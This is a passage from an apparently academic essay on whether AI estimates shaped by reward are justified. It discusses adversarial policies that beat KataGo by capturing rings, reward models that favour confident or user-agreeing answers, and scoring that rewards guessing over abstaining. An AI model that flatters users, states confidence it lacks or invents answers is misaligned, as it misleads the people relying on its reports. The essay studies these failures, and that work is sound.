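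Paul is a good model of a Go program rewarded only for winning, because such a program's estimates could drift as long as its moves stayed good. He is a poor model of AlphaZero, because its training compares its estimate with the result after every game. This is much as if natural selection had acted on the accuracy of Paul's beliefs about each tiger as well as on his running speed.

### Replies to the argument

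The most common reply is that origins matter only as evidence. A bad source gives a reason to expect mistakes, but people can also check for mistakes directly, and if they find few, the source no longer matters much. Katia Vavova argues that evolutionary debunkers need to give a good reason to think we are mistaken. Pointing out that we can't independently prove ourselves right isn't enough, since nobody can do that for perception either.

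This reply works better for Go than for ethics. Anyone can test the program's estimates by playing on from the position and seeing who wins, but there is no such test for the claim that people should care for their children. Street's argument is persuasive partly because we have little other evidence about whether moral claims are true.

Another reply is aimed at the second premise. Reward may depend on truth, even though the two are different. If AlphaZero had rated a hopeless position at 0.9, it would usually have lost and incurred a large penalty. So training would not have kept the estimate if it had been wrong, and the program's accuracy in ordinary positions isn't luck.

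Some independent evidence supports this. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero, using the same method for chess, discovered each of the 12 most common human openings on its own and played it frequently. That agreement is meaningful because the program had never seen a human game. Reward can also take a learner beyond what people already know. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives the example of "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which contradicted centuries of accepted wisdom.

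How much the origin matters also depends on one's theory of justification. For a plain process reliabilist, it doesn't matter. If a monkey at a keyboard happened to type AlphaZero's millions of weights, the resulting program would be exactly as reliable as the original, and its estimates would be equally justified. Lyons would treat the two programs differently, because he requires that learning and innate constraints shaped the system.

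Philosophers who appeal to proper function would agree. Plantinga holds that a true belief counts as knowledge when healthy faculties produced it, in the sort of environment they were designed for, according to a design that successfully aims at truth. Others, such as Peter Graham, hold that a function can come from a history of selection. A heart is for pumping blood, for example, because pumping blood kept hearts in existence. On that view, the value estimate is for predicting results, because training kept the changes that improved its predictions. The critic's first premise then supports the claim that the judgement is justified. The monkey's copy would have no function, so its judgements would not be justified.

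I find the reply about covariation the most convincing of these, but it has a limit.

Training can link reward to truth only in positions that come up in training, and those come from games the program plays against itself.

### Beating the program with bad play

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, searched for positions that KataGo misjudges. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It began with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own side's moves. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it improved.

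The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It lured KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules in use. The researchers blocked this tactic by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, then trained a new adversary.

The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones that links up in a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures all of it. Wang and colleagues measured KataGo's search in visits, roughly the number of simulations it runs before each move.

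| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but not nearly enough. The researchers estimate that it is already much stronger than the best human at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer.

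The adversary is a weak Go player that even amateurs beat, but its strategy is simple enough for people to copy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

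### Sure of winning until the last moment

For most of a game it went on to lose, KataGo typically put its chance of winning at over 99%. That estimate often collapsed just one move before the adversary captured the ring. The adversary was by far the weaker player, but its training had included games that ended this way. Its forecasts were less confident and changed much more slowly.

At 4,096 visits KataGo won 2.7% of these games, so for long stretches its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 96 percentage points. This overconfidence would barely show in an ordinary calibration test. If such a ring decided one game in a thousand, and KataGo misjudged every one of those games, the expected calibration error over all games would rise by at most about 0.001.

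Wu offers an explanation in the discussion thread *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. To judge whether a group is safe, a player counts its liberties, the empty points next to it. Each layer of KataGo's network passes information only between neighbouring points. Wu suspects that the network in effect keeps a running count, moving from stone to stone and adding each stone's liberties. This works for a group with ends, but in a large ring the count would keep circling, so the same liberties would be counted two or three times and a doomed group would look safe.

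He was over 70% confident in the gist of this. His best evidence is that editing the position to break the ring, without otherwise changing the tactical situation, removes the misjudgement. Posting elsewhere as lightvector, in *Ars Technica article about go*, he estimates that such a method works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. When it fails, the group often survives anyway, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn the correct method. The method is a shortcut, like the pneumonia classifier's use of the metal token, but it works almost everywhere, whereas the token misled the classifier at the next hospital.

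Self-play may also have kept the mistake from being corrected. If both sides' networks rate an endangered ring as safe, neither side attacks it, so the ring survives and appears to have been safe. The doctor who spread typhoid with his own hands had his predictions confirmed in a similar way, although his patients really did fall ill. KataGo's estimate may correctly forecast a game against itself and still be badly wrong about what a better-informed opponent could do.

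A Go network can make confident mistakes even without an opponent who hunts for them. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) tested a network on a book problem in which Black can save a group by letting White capture some stones and then capturing in return. In one position from the problem, the network gave White a value of 0.99, almost the maximum. The researchers suspect that the pattern was too rare in the training data.

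### Is the test fair?

Perhaps anybody would lose to an opponent who had practised against a frozen copy of them. One commenter in the thread argues that someone who could query a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times would presumably find a way to beat him. The adversary did practise a lot, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training.

The objection is partly fair, because a 97% loss rate doesn't measure KataGo's general strength. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* quotes Shin as saying before the 2026 match that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". But Carlsen would grow suspicious after losing the same way twice, whereas KataGo's weights stay the same from one game to the next. The trap is also simple enough that a person can easily explain to a novice how to avoid it.

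### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the attack already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further against a repaired May 2023 network, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

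In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair again after KataGo had received more than twice as much of the practice. They also tested two repairs of their own. In one, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, so that the program faced each new version of the attack. In the other, they replaced the network with a vision transformer, which doesn't depend on passing information from neighbour to neighbour. They then trained a fresh attacker against each defended program.

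| Repair | New attacker's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Practice from hand-made ring positions (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The repairs did make attacks harder. One attacker beat the nine-round program in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096. Every repair still failed against a persistent attacker, and most of the successful attacks used some variant of the ring. One exception got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

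The transformer was vulnerable too, which counts against part of Wu's explanation, since passing messages between neighbours can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues allow that a much deeper transformer might do better. They suggest self-play as a likely remaining cause, because playing an opponent with identical strength and habits does little to make a program explore. A shortage of examples doesn't fully explain the failure either, since the nine-round program had plenty. It learned to handle each kind of ring it met, but not rings in general, even though human players find the variants about equally easy to defend against.

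People have an advantage here because someone can tell them the rule. Biederman and Shiffrar's novices needed only a minute with a sheet of instructions, while KataGo can only play more games.

Its developers have kept training it against known blind spots, work that KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes as continuing through 2025. It is unclear how much of the weakness remains. In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie claimed, in a livestream reported by 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), that people can still beat the best programs by deliberately playing like a fool. His claim fits what the experiments found, though it isn't experimental evidence itself.

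### Which estimates are justified

If the program's estimates count as beliefs, a reliabilist can say that most of them are justified, because they come from a process that is right far more often than any human player. Training by reward did not prevent this. But the process that produced the 99% estimate in front of a doomed ring is very unreliable in positions with large rings, despite being very reliable on average. Buijsman's proposal to count only similar cases sensibly implies that this estimate is unjustified, provided that one knows rings are the similarity that matters.

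Wu had noticed that programs of this kind misjudged large rings, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before them, even though KataGo had been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to analyse their games. Given this excellent track record, a player in 2021 was reasonable to trust KataGo's figure, although she would have been wrong to believe it in a ring position.

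The argument from origins is therefore too strong as a general objection, but its first premise can still help people find where a program may fail. Someone who knows that the estimates came from self-play can look for positions that self-play rarely produces and mistakes that two copies of the same program would never exploit. The program's own confidence doesn't help identify these weaknesses, since KataGo was over 99% confident in the games it was about to lose.

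## A chat assistant trained on human approval

The rules of Go determine who won a game, regardless of what anyone thought of the moves. Most questions people ask a chat assistant have no comparable rules for scoring answers, so developers train it on people's opinions of its answers. People can prefer a false answer to a true one, so reward is less closely tied to truth than it is in Go. The strength of this connection depends on what readers can check, and it differs between the answer and the confidence expressed in it.

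### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which was better at doing what users asked. The work had three stages.

1. Contractors and the researchers gathered good answers to about 13,000 requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage still gives the model corrections, as pretraining does.
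2. For about 33,000 requests, contractors ranked between four and nine answers. The researchers split each ranking into pairs and trained a reward model to predict which answer in a pair the contractor had preferred.
3. The language model answered another set of about 31,000 requests and the reward model scored each answer. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusted the language model to earn higher scores.

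The reward model gives each answer a single number, $r$. The chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Training applies log loss to these forecasts, so the reward model learns how often people prefer one kind of answer to another. Every comparison corrects the model, but only about what people approve of. It forecasts approval about as well as anyone could expect. Reward models picked the answer preferred by contractors they hadn't been trained on 69.6% of the time, while the contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

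### How approval sharpens a probability

Training on the score alone could push the language model towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they had after the first stage. If that model gave answer $y$ the probability $\pi_0(y)$, and the new model gives it $\pi(y)$, training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

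The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the probabilities haven't changed and grows as they move further from their original values. The number $\beta$ determines how heavily this divergence is penalized.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the probabilities that maximise this quantity:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

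Here $Z$ just makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we solve the equation for $r(y)$ and substitute the result into $J$, we get $\beta \ln Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best choice.

Suppose the model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and its only rival 0.3. The reward model scores the first answer higher by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Since $e^{1/0.5} = e^2 \approx 7.39$, the new probability of the first answer is

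$$\frac{0.7 \times 7.39}{0.7 \times 7.39 + 0.3} \approx 0.95$$

and the rival drops to about 0.05. A stiffer penalty, with $\beta$ at 5, would have held the first answer to 0.74.

To justify raising their confidence in the first answer from 0.7 to 0.95, a person would need evidence about 7.4 times as likely if that answer is right as if the rival is. The model has received no such evidence. Training has only moved it towards the answer people tend to prefer.

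Training can still improve the answers. Suppose the first answer is right on 70% of many questions like this one. The original model is perfectly calibrated, but it is right only $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$ of the time because it picks answers at random according to their probabilities. After training, it is right about 68% of the time because it nearly always picks the first answer. However, it now gives that answer a probability of 95%, although the answer is right only 70% of the time. If people prefer the rival answer, perhaps because it is a popular misconception, the same calculation shows that training raises the rival's probability from 30% to 76%.

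Real training may not reach this optimum. Methods other than PPO also push a model towards preferred answers. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same formula but trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls DPO a standard alternative for models whose weights are public. It also describes Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles. This method needs fewer human judgements, but its results depend on the quality of the principles.

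### GPT-4 before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an early public example. The pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after RLHF. Calibration Ledger's web page *GPT-4 (OpenAI)* summarises the result and describes it as a rare case of a developer acknowledging such a finding. OpenAI also reported that post-training improved GPT-4's scores on measures of factuality, so its answers got better while its calibration got worse, as in the arithmetic above.

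*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a closer comparison, testing three versions of Mistral-7B. One had only been pretrained, one had also been trained to imitate written answers, and one had then been trained with DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The paper attributes this to the training objectives, since pretraining and imitation both use a proper scoring rule and DPO doesn't. The test covers only one family of models, but the difference appears at the stage where the theory predicts it.

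Calibration also varies a lot between models for other reasons. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was right on 93% of the medical exam questions where it gave its answers an average probability of 0.96. GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of the questions where it gave its answers a similar probability.

### Asking for a figure

If post-training distorts the word probabilities, it may be better to ask the model how sure it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried this with five assistants, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. Many developers didn't release word probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by asking each question ten times and counting how often the most common answer came up. They compared this share with the confidence the model stated as a number.

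| GPT-4's calibration error (ECE) | Trivia | Science exams | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten attempts | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated confidence, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated confidence, best of four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

(Their description of ECE mentions squaring the gaps, so it is safest to compare these figures only with each other.)

Asking a model for four guesses, with a probability for each, often improved calibration a lot. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology, where people become less overconfident after considering other answers. Letting the model reason step by step before stating its confidence didn't help. Stated confidence also wasn't always better than sampling. When Claude 1 gave one guess, its stated probabilities were worse than its sampled shares on both science exam questions and questions about misconceptions.

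All of these models date from 2023, and the small models in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* don't fit the finding. Reward also shapes the confidence figure a model states, as it does the rest of the answer.

### Reward models that prefer high confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, examined reward models as a possible source of overconfidence. They took pairs of preferred and rejected answers from a standard test set and added a line stating confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, with the score chosen at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. A good reward model should favour high confidence on a good answer and low confidence on a poor one.

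| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 | Llama reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same preferred answer: chose high confidence | 97% | 60% | 97% |
| Same rejected answer: chose high confidence | 87% | 59% | 94% |
| No confidence stated: chose the rejected answer | 8% | 25% | 17% |
| Rejected answer with high confidence, preferred one with low: chose the rejected answer | 59% | 36% | 52% |

All three reward models favoured high confidence even on rejected answers. The effect was much weaker in Tulu 2, a DPO-trained model that can serve as a reward model because its probabilities imply a reward for each answer. With ArmoRM, a high stated confidence was enough to make the rejected answer score higher than the preferred one more than half the time.

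Raters may reject an answer for its length or tone, so the rejected answers in the test weren't all false. The test also can't show where the reward models' preference for confidence came from. Raters are unlikely to have directly rewarded a line like "Confidence: 9", because the data used to train reward models seldom contain confidence figures. More probably, the reward models learned to favour assured prose and extended this to numbers.

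Leng and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, PPO-M, trains the reward model further on each answer with both high and low confidence attached. The model learns to score the preferred answer higher when the stated confidence is high, and the rejected answer higher when the stated confidence is low. Afterwards, the Llama reward model scored the high-confidence version of a rejected answer higher 38% of the time, down from 94%, and was about as good as before at choosing between answers without confidence figures.

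The second remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence line, lets the reward model score the bare answer, and compares that score $\hat r$ with a running average $\Delta$ of recent scores. If the language model had stated confidence $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1, it receives

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 2 earns 2.8 with a stated confidence of 0.9, but 1.2 with a confidence of 0.1. An answer that scores 0 earns −0.8 with the higher confidence and 0.8 with the lower.

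Neither method checks answers for correctness, which makes both easier to apply, but both therefore train the model to be confident about answers that the reward model scores highly. Even for predicting those scores, PPO-C's reward isn't a proper scoring rule. It is linear in the stated confidence $s$, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 1 whenever the expected score is above average and 0 otherwise.

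They still worked reasonably well. The table shows the calibration error for Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, when it reasoned step by step.

| Test | Before RLHF | Plain PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.437 | 0.257 | 0.191 | 0.155 |
| Science exams | 0.094 | 0.086 | 0.039 | 0.018 |
| Common sense | 0.193 | 0.177 | 0.156 | 0.117 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.428 | 0.329 |
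| Counting objects | 0.455 | 0.365 | 0.286 | 0.253 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.464 | 0.431 | 0.433 | 0.380 |

Leng and colleagues ran 24 such comparisons, covering two models, six tests and two ways of prompting. PPO-C had a lower error than plain PPO in all 24, and PPO-M did in 23. Scores for general conversation hardly changed.

In the table, plain PPO lowered Llama's calibration error in 9 of 12 comparisons, although Leng and colleagues write that it made calibration worse. For Mistral, the other model, it raised the error in 8 of 12, mostly by very little. Llama's error probably fell because its accuracy improved, rising from 55% to 74% on school mathematics. If a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE to accuracy gives its average confidence. By that estimate, Llama's average confidence on school mathematics was about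 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after. The same calculation gives a higher average confidence after PPO in all 12 Llama comparisons. PPO seems to have made an already overconfident model slightly more confident and, on most tests, more accurate.

The remedies did less for discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In 7 of the 12 Llama comparisons, PPO-M discriminated worse than plain PPO, as measured by AUROC. When Llama had to answer mathematics questions without working them out first, it got only about one in ten right, and its calibration error stayed above 0.8 under every method.

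### The same bias in newer reward models

Leng and colleagues tested reward models from 2024 or earlier, and developers have had time to fix them since. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led a standard ranking at the time. It added a hedge to some answers ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..."). All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. When the hedge was on the right answer instead, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

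The researchers reduced this bias with a fairly simple fix. They averaged each reward model's internal activity over hedged answers and over flat ones, took the difference between the two averages, and subtracted that component from the activity whenever the model scored an answer. The penalty for hedging shrank in all five reward models, which then tended to score flat answers higher on questions they got right and hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%.

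Agreement with the user was harder to fix. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favoured the answer that agreed with the user 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. Subtracting a component didn't help much, because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with right ones. Users are often right, so a reward model that penalised all agreement would penalise many good answers.

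Fein and colleagues didn't examine how far language models pick up these biases when they train on such rewards.

### Rewarding agreement with wrong answers

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested how sycophancy affects calibration by deliberately rewarding it. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 trivia questions, each paired with a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. The model gained 1 point for agreeing with the user, lost 1 for contradicting them, and gained 0.2 for any other response. It also received a bonus of up to 0.5 for using words such as "definitely" and "certainly". For comparison, Sahoo trained a second copy to imitate correct answers to the same questions and left a third unchanged.

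All three then answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions on school subjects and moral scenarios, with confidence measured by the probability of the chosen option.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 |
| Trained on correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 |
| Rewarded for agreeing with wrong answers | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 |

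The results don't show the collapse that the paper's title describes. The version rewarded for agreement had the largest error, but it was only 0.006 higher than the untouched model's and 0.004 to 0.005 higher than the other version's. If the training had made no difference, gaps at least this large would appear by chance about 40% of the time (p = 0.38 and 0.41).

Sahoo also rescaled each model's probabilities with a more flexible version of temperature scaling, fitted on 200 questions with known answers. On the remaining 800, the untouched model had the highest error, at 0.060, compared with 0.042 for the model rewarded for agreement and 0.037 for the one trained on correct answers. Sahoo treats the small gap between the last two as lasting damage from the reward for agreement. That interpretation is hard to accept because the untouched model did worse than both.

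The null result doesn't show that rewarding agreement is harmless. Sahoo estimates that it would take 5,000 to 10,000 test questions to detect a difference this small. There may also have been little agreement to reward. The training method compares four attempts at each question and strengthens the better-scoring ones, so if all four contradict the user, there is no agreement to strengthen. Before training, the model corrected the user in two of the three prompts Sahoo checked. It had already been tuned to follow instructions, so some of its resistance to flattering users may have come from earlier post-training. The experiment also rewarded confident *wording* but measured option probabilities on a different kind of question, and a model could learn to agree enthusiastically with users while its probabilities stayed much the same.

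### The "polite liar"

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that the problem is deeper than a correctable bias. He draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. A liar must track the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter cares only about how he comes across, not about what is true. DeVilling argues that RLHF builds this indifference into a model. Raters choose answers that seem helpful and polished, and mark down answers that admit ignorance. The reward model learns these preferences, and the language model learns to satisfy them. He writes that in such a system "truth carries no gradient", meaning that nothing in training pushes the model towards it. On his reading of Frankfurt, the output is bullshit even if the model has no intentions, so despite the title he isn't accusing it of lying.

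In one of his examples, an assistant with no access to shipping records is asked about a parcel and replies that it should arrive in three to five business days. In another, a model gives 70% confidence to each of 50 answers and gets 35 right, but states them all flatly. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but a reader of the text gets no warning about the 15 mistakes. The second example is a fair criticism of anyone who measures only word probabilities.

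The claim about the gradient is too strong, however. Suppose raters can check an answer and choose the right one 90% of the time. The reward model then learns to score right answers higher by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, and that pushes the language model towards truth quite firmly. If raters can't tell and choose at random, the difference is zero, and DeVilling is right. If a falsehood is more convincing than the truth, the difference is negative and the reward is worse than indifferent. Everything depends on which of these situations is common. (For some tasks a program can do the checking, and developers can reward correctness directly.)

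Ouyang and colleagues offer some evidence that raters notice falsehoods. They asked contractors to consider whether answers were truthful, but to put helpfulness first during training when the two conflicted. On tasks such as summarising a supplied document, where a rater can compare the answer with the source, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On questions about common misconceptions, where raters may share the mistake, the improvement was small, and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. When instructed to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT tended to give truthful but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 was more likely to state falsehoods confidently. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of approval, because InstructGPT had also learned from the written answers in the first stage.

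Pretraining matters too. If raters can't tell two answers apart, both get the same reward, and the formula for $\pi^*$ leaves their odds unchanged. A model that favoured the first answer by 7 to 3 before RLHF still does afterwards. When the reward doesn't distinguish between answers, the penalty for drifting therefore preserves whatever accuracy pretraining supplied. In practice, some of that accuracy can be lost. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered scores on several public tests, and they recovered much of the loss by mixing some pretraining back in.

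Neither reply does much to justify the model's confidence. A rater who can't tell which of two answers is right can still tell which one sounds surer, and may reward it. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to state an answer flatly or with a hedge, and the flat version earns 1 point more. With $\beta$ at 0.5, training will make it state the answer flatly 88% of the time, even if the odds between the right answer and its rivals haven't changed. DeVilling's description fits how these models talk much better than what they say. They may be more like a well-read clerk whose employer has trained him never to sound doubtful.

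### The answer and the confidence attached to it

For a process reliabilist, whether an assistant's answer is justified (if it counts as a belief at all) depends on how often the process that produced it gives right answers. That process includes pretraining as well as the raters' choices, and training on approval doesn't rule out its being reliable. Its reliability may be uneven, as KataGo's was. It may be very reliable on a well-documented matter that raters could check but not on a popular misconception, even if the two answers read equally well.

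An assistant's confidence has to be assessed separately from its answer, because "I'm certain" is a further claim about how likely the answer is to be right. Training that favours this claim on good and poor answers alike doesn't make it reliable, even when the answer is true. The claim could still be mostly right on easy questions, but only because nearly every answer to them is correct.

A track record helps here too. If tests on similar questions show that the assistant's "90%" answers are right 70% of the time, the reader can treat the next "90%" as 70%. But people often ask an assistant about things where they can't find out whether it was right.

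## A reasoning model rewarded only for right answers

A program can mark the answer to a mathematics problem with a known result, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and developers train them with RLVR, which gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A good checker gives no reward for a persuasive falsehood, so the objection to training on approval mostly doesn't apply to the answer. It still applies to the model's confidence, which the checker doesn't score.

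### A reward that ignores confidence

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting a problem right. If it answers, its expected reward is

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0 = 0.3$$

The model earns the same 0.3 on average whether it adds "I'm certain", "this is a guess" or an honest "30%". In general, the expected reward is the chance $p$ of being right, whatever confidence the model states, so training doesn't reward accurate confidence or correct inflated confidence. Saying "I don't know" instead of answering earns 0.

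Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of scoring, whatever the test-taker believes. At least one possible answer has some chance of being right, and any chance is better than a certain zero. Someone with no idea of a stranger's birthday can earn 1/365 of a point on average by naming a random date. (The paper appeared in *Nature* after a 2025 preprint, and three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.)

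The reward also changes the probabilities the model gives to its answers. Suppose 100 training problems look alike to the model, which can't tell in which of them the first of two answers is right. It is right in 70. If the model gives the first answer a probability $q$ every time, its average reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

The expected reward keeps rising until $q$ reaches 1, whereas log loss is lowest at 0.7. The model therefore does best by always giving the first answer. Its accuracy improves, but it now gives 100% probability to an answer that is right 70% of the time. Training on approval also sharpens probabilities, but here it happens even though the reward always matches whether the answer is correct.

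### Errors left over from pretraining

A model may produce confident falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations, even before it is trained with rewards. The preprint *Why language models hallucinate* describes a model that was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads to such errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates that if the text continued, about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays it hadn't yet given. A model that imitates the text well will state such people's birthdays just as often, but it will get the dates right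 only about once in 365 times. So about 20% of the birthdays it writes will be wrong. Texts repeat the capitals of most countries many times, and models rarely get those wrong.

Behind this example is a more general theorem that compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training distribution and half false ones picked at random. A researcher sorts the pile using the model's probabilities, accepting every statement above a cutoff and rejecting the rest. If $V$ is the set of true statements and $E$ the set of plausible false ones, then

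$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's statements that are false, and $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of the pile that is sorted incorrectly. The cutoff is $1/|E|$, the probability each false statement would have if the model spread all its probability evenly over them.

A false statement above the cutoff adds $1/(2|E|)$ to the sorting error, but the model writes it with a probability of more than $1/|E|$, at least twice as much. True statements below the cutoff cause errors less directly. A calibrated model gives the statements below the cutoff the same total probability as the training distribution does. The true ones can account for very little of it, since each has at most $1/|E|$ and there are usually far fewer true statements than false ones. For example, each person's birthday has one right date and 364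 wrong ones. The rest of the probability goes to false statements.

The last term, $\delta$, measures calibration. It is the difference between the share of training text and the share of the model's own writing that the model gives a probability above the cutoff. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because if the two shares differed, scaling the probabilities above the cutoff up or down would reduce the log loss.

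Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model that has learned not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated as measured by $\delta$, which compares the model's writing with the training text. A model that writes "I don't know" where the text would have given a date no longer matches the text. It is still calibrated in the sense that matters to a user if it is right 90% of the time when it gives its confidence as "90%".

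The birthday result assumes facts with no pattern, each of which can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues cite a follow-up study by Miao and Kearns that largely confirms the predicted link between hallucination and facts seen once. But the result gives only a minimum error rate, and other errors need other explanations. For example, models often invent references to books and articles, although real references tend to appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

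Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished assistant. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, points out that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Whether it learns to abstain depends on later training.

### Tests that count "I don't know" as wrong

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests of language models and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, an unhelpful reply scores 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair reply with factual errors can score 5 or 6. Many graders are also language models, which sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. This weakness matters for RLVR too.

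Such scoring can favour the less trustworthy of two models, as happened when Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini because it guessed more often. On the questions each model answered, GPT-5-mini was right 43% of the time, compared with 21% for o4-mini. When the instructions told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy, by 21.8% to 20.2%.

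Such tests don't train a model directly, but developers use the results to choose data, designs and algorithms. RLVR, by contrast, uses the same scoring as the training signal. Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives that accuracy tests cause hallucination to persist, but they didn't train models under different scoring rules to measure the effect.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The traditional remedy is to take points away for mistakes. If a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$, the expected score for answering is $p - (1-p)L$. This is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above some threshold $t$, an examiner should therefore set

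$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

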